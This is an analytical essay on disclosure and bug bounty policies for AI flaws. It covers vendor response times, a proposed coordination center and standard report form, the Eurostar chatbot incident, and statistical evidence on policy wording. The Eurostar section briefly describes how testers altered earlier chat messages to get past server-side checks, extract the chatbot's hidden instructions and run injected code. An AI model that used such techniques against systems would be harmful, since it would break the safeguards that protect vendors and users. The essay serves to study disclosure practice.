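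Vendors find it easier to promise an acknowledgement than a repair. Anthropic's three-day limit covers only the acknowledgement. After that, the company promises "best efforts" to keep the researcher updated and finish its investigation promptly. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, goes further for its own systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets a series of deadlines counted from the day it receives a report, starting at seven working days. Bounty hunters ranked poor responsiveness as a much bigger difficulty than limits on publication, so a timetable like this might do more to keep them than a looser publication rule.

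The eight vendors that kept a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems used forms, buttons inside the product or an address for the safety team. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that software engineers receive ordinary bug reports and data scientists receive AI reports. If so, separate channels make sense, because engineers may not be able to retrain a model. A separate channel can also pay for reports, as Google's abuse program does.

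The researcher has to classify the flaw before anyone at the company has looked at it. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant leak someone's mail, she could reasonably send the report to either team, and only one of them may pay. A vendor could remove this risk by promising to forward misdirected reports and judge them as if they had gone to the right team.

Some channels also make anonymous reporting difficult. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to use a HackerOne email address when they create accounts for testing and to label their traffic with their HackerOne name. This helps the company distinguish tests from attacks and may keep researchers from being banned by mistake, but it also identifies them from the start.

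### When the tool runs on another company's model

Suppose a startup's homework helper runs on a larger company's model, and a researcher gets it to reveal a pupil's essay. The model may have followed an instruction it should have ignored, or the startup may have given it access to essays it did not need. If the researcher knows which model it is, she can sometimes narrow down the cause by trying a similar prompt on the model directly. But both companies may need to act, since the startup can restrict access to the essays and the larger company can train the model to resist the instruction in other products too.

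In Piao and colleagues' sample, 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. The more useful policy therefore often belongs to a model provider whose name the user never sees. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI tools either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model provider, or name the AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those companies' policies.

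Having the startup forward the report to the model's developer is easier for the researcher, but she has to trust the startup to do it. If she wants to tell the developer herself, the startup's publication rule may forbid it, because a ban on telling third parties normally includes the developer. An exception for other affected vendors would let her warn both companies without making the flaw public.

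### A standard report and a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common way to handle such reports. Its 34 authors come from AI research, software security, law and policy, and include staff at Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The paper does not test whether its recommendations would produce more reports.

One recommendation is a standard form for reporting flaws. The researcher identifies the system and when she tested it, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to fix first. Some fields are optional, and the form fills in others automatically. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding statistics on how often the problem occurs.

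These statistics could make a report of bias much more convincing to the vendor than one screenshot of an unfair mark. Suppose a teacher submits each of 20 essays to a homework helper under the same two pupils' names, changing nothing else, and the two marks differ every time. If one name gets the lower mark on 16 of the essays, the pattern is unlikely to be chance, because if names had no effect, that name would get the lower mark on at least 16 essays only about 0.6% of the time.

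The proposal also includes rules of engagement, which set out how researchers may test, and a safe harbor. A vendor would commit not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken the rules, so it could not rely on its own judgment of whether she acted in good faith. The policy would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws that several systems share. A researcher would send the center one report, and it would forward copies to everyone who might need to act, such as model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and help handle vendors' requests for more time. Researchers would no longer have to guess which companies use a model, and a vendor could not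 keep a flaw secret indefinitely by refusing to reply.

HackerOne supports the idea. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets argue for a "default to disclosure" approach and a central hub that would analyze flaws across companies. HackerOne sells reporting services, so it would benefit if more vendors set up programs. A hub that stored unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is a good reason to limit how long it keeps the details of each flaw.

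Part of this system now exists. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that is available as a live demonstration. Its developers drew on earlier work with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Anyone can fill in a form to produce a report that other software can read. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, the user can then send the report to AI developers, model-hosting platforms, incident databases, government agencies or the university's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC.

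FLARE-AI does much of the routing of reports, and existing organizations such as CERT/CC can coordinate among vendors. But the form cannot make a company reply or fix a flaw, and its operators have no authority to set publication dates for the whole industry.

In February 2026, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported on US government plans for a center through which companies and agencies could exchange threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports tied to AI systems. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group announced in July as bringing AI developers together with providers of essential services to deal with vulnerabilities that AI systems find. The group is therefore little help to someone who has found a flaw in the AI itself.

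### Eurostar's chatbot

The train operator Eurostar had a disclosure policy when the British security firm Pen Test Partners found weaknesses in its customer service chatbot in 2025. According to CX Today's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the chatbot sent the entire conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message. The server properly checked only the newest message. A tester could therefore alter an earlier message, add a harmless new one and get the altered text past the safeguards. Pen Test Partners used this to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, and also found that the chat window would run code inserted into a reply.

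The February 2025 version of Eurostar's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gave an email address and promised to deal promptly with reports that followed the policy. It offered no payment and no safe harbor. Eurostar reserved the right to respond "appropriately" to extortion attempts and required researchers to keep everything they learned about its systems confidential, with no end date.

Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar on June 11, 2025, and wrote again a week later, but received no answer to either message, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. After nearly a month, the firm sent a private LinkedIn message to Eurostar's head of security, who told it to use the disclosure program, which it had already done. Weeks later, Eurostar had no record of the report because it had changed or outsourced its reporting process in the meantime.

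The firm also says that a Eurostar security executive suggested its persistence could look like blackmail. Ross Donald, the firm's head of testing, said there had been no threat. He wrote in a blog post, "I think the definition of blackmail requires a threat ..." (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure*, 2025).

Eurostar told City AM that it encourages responsible disclosure, reviews all reports carefully and had promptly addressed issues found during early testing. But SiliconANGLE reports that Eurostar acknowledged overlooking the original email, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to review all reports carefully. Eurostar also told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. The statement as City AM published it does not address the blackmail remark, so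 the evidence for that remark is Pen Test Partners' account.

The flaws may have been less serious than the headlines suggested. A developer writing as mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, argues that most of them were expected behavior or chances to strengthen the chatbot, and that one was a minor web bug. Pen Test Partners said it had not tried to reach other customers' data. If Eurostar's staff shared the developer's view, they could have told the firm so in a short reply in June.

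Eurostar broke its promise to act promptly because nobody read the email. Better wording alone would not have fixed that, but a few additions might have helped. If Eurostar had promised an acknowledgement within five days and named someone to contact after that, a second message to a manager would have been part of the procedure, and the manager would have had less reason to find it suspicious. With an end date for confidentiality, the firm would have known when it could publish. In the version of the policy online in March 2026, Eurostar had replaced the email address with a link to a separate reporting site but left the other terms unchanged.

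### Rules against AI-written reports

Vendors have also been making it harder to submit a report, mainly because of a flood of AI-written ones. The flood led Google to pause part of its open-source program and GitHub to split its bounty, but programs more commonly respond by asking for proof. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports that are from automated scanners or written by AI, and researchers must check every vulnerability themselves and supply a working demonstration. ENISA refuses raw scanner output and requires a demonstration and evidence of validation for anything found with AI tools.

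Neither organization forbids using AI. A researcher with weak English can have a model write her report to Anthropic, as long as the flaw is real and her demonstration works. Piao and colleagues found two vendors whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including one that requires them to disclose it. Requiring researchers to disclose AI use seems less useful than asking for proof, since people who send hundreds of unchecked reports are unlikely to be careful about disclosing it, while an honest researcher may worry that admitting it will count against her.

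Proving a flaw takes time, which raises c, the cost of writing a report, in the first section's formula. In the original example, reporting was worth $200 to the researcher, so she would give up if the proof took $250 worth of extra work. The vendor might still benefit. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 50 are genuine, and a proof requirement stops 90% of the worthless reports and 20% of the genuine ones. Its staff now read 135 reports instead of 1,000, and 40 of them, or about 30%, are genuine, up from 5%. Ten real flaws also go unreported each month, which the staff won't notice, although they will notice the shorter queue.

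These numbers are invented because there seems to be no good measurement of how many genuine reporters such rules turn away. The effect is probably largest for people who find flaws by accident. A professional usually writes a demonstration anyway, but a teacher who notices unfair marks cannot write an exploit for them. She could submit the dated recordings and success counts suggested earlier, which would serve the same purpose.

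Anthropic's safeguards could make it harder to produce the demonstration its bounty requires. The company intends Fable 5 to block exploit development, and it expects to block bug bounty work, among other activities, until it can better identify trusted users. Fable 5 may therefore refuse to help a researcher write the demonstration. She can write it herself or use another tool, but that favors people who already have the skills.

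Requiring proof will also screen out fewer reports as AI tools improve. Experts quoted by Babu say that Mythos can find vulnerabilities and devise ways to exploit them. A working demonstration from such a model would still show that a flaw is real, but producing one would take too little effort to limit the number of reports. Vendors would then have to hire more people to deal with real flaws, automate more of the triage, or favor researchers they already know. The last option is the cheapest, but it would make it harder for a newcomer with one good finding to get an answer.

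## Whether changing a policy's text has been shown to change the number of reports

An AI vendor deciding whether to rewrite a clause in its disclosure policy needs to know whether the new wording would cause more researchers to report flaws. Evidence that companies with good policies receive many reports doesn't show this, because the two can go together for other reasons. An increase in reports after a policy change doesn't show it either. If a vendor adds a safe harbor in January and its monthly reports rise from 40 to 60 by June, something other than the new clause may have caused the increase.

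The vendor's general competence is one such reason. A company whose lawyers approve a safe harbor probably also has engineers who answer reports, and researchers may report because they expect an answer. Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues (2026), in *People were not happy when admitting mistakes*, interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organizations and describe running a disclosure program as partly a matter of overcoming defensiveness. An organization that has overcome it may both write a welcoming policy and treat researchers well, and either could bring in reports.

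Companies also seldom change one clause at a time. A vendor that adds a safe harbor may widen the program's scope and raise its rewards in the same week, then announce all the changes on its blog. Some researchers will first learn about the program from that announcement, and they might have sent their reports regardless of the policy's wording.

The number of reports can also be misleading. If a policy change brings in 20 extra reports and 18 are worthless, engineers lose time and users gain little. Changing the policy's scope also changes which reports count as valid. If a vendor used to reject ten reports a month because they concerned jailbreaks and now accepts them, its monthly count of valid reports rises by ten even though researchers have done nothing differently. A fair comparison would judge reports from both periods by the same scope.

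### Rules and results on HackerOne

The most direct evidence on policy text comes from Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*. In January 2016 they downloaded the rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne. For 77 of these they could also get a history of rule changes, bugs fixed and researchers thanked. They found the date of each program's last major rewrite and calculated how many bugs the company had fixed per year since then.

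| Length of the rules | Programs | Average bugs fixed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 words | 13 | 49 |
| 250 to 500 words | 36 | 36 |
| 500 to 750 words | 16 | 67 |
| Over 750 words | 12 | 189 |

The programs with the longest rules fixed by far the most bugs, though those with the shortest rules fixed more than the next group up. Laszka and colleagues also measured readability with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence and word length and is higher for easier texts. The average was 39.6, roughly the reading level of someone with some college education, and the rules of 18 programs scored below 30, which is very difficult. The score doesn't account for technical terms or tables, so it may overstate how hard some rules are for researchers to read.

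The team then recorded whether each program's rules covered duplicate reports, legal action and publication. Programs with a legal clause fixed an average of 134 bugs a year, compared with 50 for those without one. The averages with and without a publication clause were 102 and 36, and those with and without a duplicate clause were 117 and 29.

Older and richer programs might have both more clauses and more bugs, so Laszka and colleagues ran a regression on the 54 programs with enough data. The regression estimates how many more bugs are associated with each feature of the text among programs with similar average bounties, ages and website popularity. The table gives the results of the fullest version, with ranges of two standard errors either side of each estimate, or roughly 95% intervals.

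| Feature of the rules | Estimated difference in bugs fixed | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Has a publication clause | 60 | 12 to 109 |
| Has a duplicate clause | 47 | 3 to 92 |
| Offers source code | 46 | −9 to 100 |
| Has a legal clause | 23 | −32 to 78 |
| 100 more words | 1 | −9 to 11 |

Readability, tested in a separate version of the model, made no clear difference. When length was the only feature in the model, 100 extra words were associated with 18 more bugs. That figure fell to nine after the team controlled for bounty, age and popularity, and to about one after they added the policy's clauses. Length therefore seems to matter mainly because it is correlated with these other factors, so padding a policy is unlikely to bring a vendor more reports.

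The positive results for clauses are also hard to turn into advice. The regression covers each program's whole history, so it relates the rules in force in January 2016 to bugs that researchers may have reported before the company wrote those rules. A program that often receives duplicate reports, for example, may add a clause about them, in which case the reports led to the clause. Laszka and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the bugs fixed after the last major rewrite of the rules. The effects were in the same direction, but the team thought the sample was too small for a reliable result.

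They also recorded whether a clause existed, not whether it favored the researcher. A legal clause could cover when the company would sue as well as when it would not. HackerOne's own guidelines already let researchers publish 180 days after reporting, so a company that added a publication clause may have been making the rules stricter. The estimate of 60 extra bugs is therefore not evidence that permission to publish increases reports, and the estimate for legal clauses is only weak evidence about the effect of safe harbors.

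The outcome was the number of bugs fixed, which depends on the company's engineers as well as on researchers. This count excludes invalid reports and real flaws that nobody repaired. Laszka and colleagues point out that programs with long rules may simply have a wider scope, which gives researchers more places to find bugs. They write at one point that the clauses can have "a very strong impact on the success of a program", but the data better support their later statement that rules "could have" an effect.

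### New programs and overloaded ones

Walshe and colleagues later extended this work to unpaid programs and sorted the contents of policies into 12 elements. Piao and colleagues expanded the list to 15 for their study of AI vendors. A vendor can use such a list to see what its policy lacks, but not to tell how many reports each element brings.

*An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, used data from late 2018 and early 2019 on 212 HackerOne programs and 99 Bugcrowd programs. A program could expect an average of 13 valid reports a month, but a new one could receive as many as 20 a day. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 vulnerabilities within a week of opening its program. Walshe and Simpson suggest that researchers move to new programs to find the easy bugs first. A vendor that publishes its first full policy on the day it opens a program will therefore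 probably see a burst of reports and then a decline under almost any wording.

They also compared programs' average bounties with the number of reports each program received. Differences in bounty accounted for only about 5% of the variation in reports, yet researchers rank rewards among their main reasons for choosing a program. Programs differ in so many ways that comparing them can easily miss a factor that matters, so a weak correlation between safe harbor clauses and reports would not prove the clauses useless.

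Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, collected 39 survey responses from people who run programs and interviewed eight. Large numbers of low-quality reports still took up their time, much as another team had found in interviews conducted in 2015 and 2016. Walshe and Simpson also cite work by Li and Zhao on how operators can control the number of submissions by defining scope. If overloaded programs narrow their scope, a survey of policies could find narrow scopes at companies that receive many reports, even though a narrow scope discourages reports.

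### A government orders the wording

A government can order many organizations to adopt similar wording at once. On September 2, 2020, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required US civilian federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they had 180 days to do so.

The directive covers several of the clauses that researchers worry about. Agencies must promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research. They must accept anonymous reports and may not require personal information, though they may invite researchers to leave contact details. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* goes further on legal action by declaring good-faith research authorized, much as the disclose.io model clause does. CISA strongly encourages agencies to keep this language unchanged.

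HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01* lists a ban on attempts to restrict researchers from telling others about a flaw. In its template, however, CISA asks researchers to give an agency "a reasonable amount of time" before they publish. An agency can apparently request a delay, but it should not make publication depend on its consent. It also may not limit testing to US citizens or to people it has vetted.

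CISA's *Annual Report 2022 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform* (2023) covers a shared reporting website that CISA opened in July 2021. By the end of 2022, agencies using it had received 4,091 distinct reports. Reviewers accepted 1,330 of these, about a third, and agencies had repaired 1,119 of the flaws.

These figures cannot show how the wording affected the number of reports, partly because there is no official count from before the directive to compare them with. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020), agencies had to publish their policies by March 2021 but only had to begin quarterly reporting on submissions that June. The earlier number was probably low, because many agencies had no formal way to receive reports. But providing a working address for reports would have raised the number even without a promise not to sue.

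Agencies also had to meet the directive's other requirements on much the same timetable. They had to update their security contacts, set up a process for answering researchers, and widen their policies to cover every system reachable from the internet by September 2022. CISA (2020) argued that consistent policies would give researchers equivalent protection across the government, but this consistency also left no similar group of civilian agencies with weaker wording for comparison.

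Comparing agencies before and after they joined the platform is more useful. They received an average of three reports, one of them valid, in the quarter before joining and 70, 16 of them valid, in the quarter after. The directive had already required them to publish a policy before the platform opened, so a new legal promise is unlikely to explain most of the increase. CISA's report quotes the Labor Department as saying it went from "very little activity to a lot of activity" just by joining.

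The increase more likely happened because researchers could now find the agencies in one place and the platform's staff handled the first review. The size of the jump may not be typical, because CISA counted the first quarter after joining, when a new program tends to attract the most attention. Some agencies may also have widened their scope in the same months. The share of valid reports fell from about a third to less than a quarter, which means that much of the increase was invalid reports that reviewers still had to check. One bug hunter featured in the report praised the platform for providing "the appropriate safe harbor", but CISA chose whom to feature.

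Later growth is also hard to interpret. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 3,246 researchers had taken part by the end of 2023, more than 1,700 of whom joined that year. Bugcrowd, which helps run the platform, says that 11 more agencies joined in 2023 and that participating agencies received an average of 155 more reports than the others. Large agencies with many websites may have been more likely to join, which could explain the difference. SC Media's *CISA touts achievements of VDP program* reports that submissions grew by 132% and valid disclosures by 82%. It is unclear whether these percentages compare single years or running totals, but submissions seem to have grown faster than valid disclosures.

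### No test of wording alone

Laszka and colleagues, Walshe and Simpson, Piao and colleagues, and CISA report no experiment or before-and-after comparison in which only the wording of a safe harbor or scope clause changed. In the closest cases, Google changed its rewards, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues varied a sentence in researchers' requests to companies rather than in the companies' policies.

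Evidence is just as lacking for AI programs. Piao and colleagues dated policy changes that would be a good starting point for a before-and-after study, but they compared those changes with AI incidents and academic papers, not with the number of reports each vendor received. HackerOne's announcement of its AI safe harbor didn't include report counts either.

A study of an AI vendor would also have to account for changes to the product. A new model may have fewer flaws than the old one, or different ones, and a new agent gives researchers more to attack. If a vendor rewrites its policy in the same month it releases a model, either change could make the number of reports rise or fall.

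### How long one vendor would have to wait

Even a vendor that changed one sentence and nothing else would have trouble measuring the effect. Suppose it receives 35 valid bugs a month, about as many as Wang and colleagues counted at Google before the reward increase, and the new sentence raises the true average by 10%, to 38.5. The vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if the sentence has no effect.

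The simplest assumption is that bugs arrive independently at a steady average rate. The monthly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. A month with an average of 35 bugs will often bring 29 or 41, so an increase of 3.5 is easy to miss. The number of months the vendor needs on each side of the change is

n = 7.84 × (35 + 38.5) / 3.5² ≈ 47

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. The sum in the middle is the variance before the change plus the variance after it, and 3.5 is the difference the vendor hopes to detect. The vendor would need almost four years of data under the old sentence and almost four more under the new one.

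The table applies the same formula to larger effects and to a program with 13 valid reports a month, the average that Walshe and Simpson found.

| True increase | Months needed on each side at 35 a month | Months needed on each side at 13 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 127 |
| 20% | 12 | 33 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |

A large effect would show up quickly. A vendor whose reports double after it rewrites its policy can be fairly sure that the increase is not due to chance, though not that the new wording caused it. An average program would need more than ten years of data from before the rewrite, and more than ten from after it, to detect a 10% increase.

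Real counts vary more than the Poisson assumption allows, because a few people send a large share of all reports. Walshe and Simpson found that 100 researchers accounted for more than half of the submissions on HackerOne. If one of them takes a holiday, a program's count can drop sharply. The uncertainty in Google's results implies a monthly variance about twice the Poisson figure, which would double the 47 months to nearly eight years on each side of the policy change. An AI vendor is unlikely to keep its policy, products and rewards unchanged for that long.

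### Testing many programs or many researchers

A platform could get an answer sooner by randomizing the wording across many programs. For example, it could recruit companies willing to adopt a stronger safe harbor, then draw lots to decide which adopt it this year and which adopt it next year. Random assignment would spread the well-run companies across both groups, and every company would end up with the stronger clause. The platform would have to give both groups equal publicity, and each company would have to honor the clause, since it is a legal commitment even during a test.

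Programs vary a great deal, so the platform would need many of them. Suppose that, after it allows for each program's past reports, the yearly totals still have a standard deviation of 50% for reasons unrelated to the wording. To detect a 10% increase, each group would need about

7.84 × 2 × 0.5² / 0.1² = 392 programs

That makes 784 programs in total, more than the 590 HackerOne programs visible to pwnkit in 2026. Detecting a 20% increase would take only 98 programs in each group, which seems feasible for a large platform. But few of these programs would cover AI systems, so a separate test of AI clauses could detect only large effects.

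In the experiment, the stronger clause could also draw reports from one group to the other without increasing the total. If each group would normally receive 100 reports and ten move to the group with the stronger clause, that group receives 110 and the other receives 90. The first group then has 22% more reports than the second, although researchers have reported no additional flaws. The platform could check for this by adding up each researcher's reports across all programs. The experiment would still provide little information about people who have never joined a platform, and companies willing to take part may already have better reputations than most.

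A survey experiment could reach some of those people. Researchers would imagine they had found a particular AI flaw, read a randomly chosen version of a vendor's policy, and say whether they would report the flaw. One version might promise not to close their accounts, and another might not mention accounts at all. Because only the text differs, a difference in the answers would be due to the text. The survey could also vary the scope, publication date and safe harbor independently to separate the effects of clauses that vendors normally change together.

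If half of the participants would report the flaw under the old wording and 60% under the new, a survey would need about 384 people for each version:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

That is more than twice the 159 people who rated factors for Akgul and colleagues. Having each participant judge several policies would reduce the number needed, and the team could recruit academics and ordinary users as well as bounty hunters.

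A survey is a weak test because participants can say they would report a flaw without risking a delayed paper, a lost account or a lawyer's letter. They also read the clause because the survey shows it to them, whereas some bounty hunters admit to skipping parts of a program's rules. A fictional vendor has no history of suing people or ignoring their emails, so the survey would measure how much researchers like a promise when they have no particular reason to doubt it.
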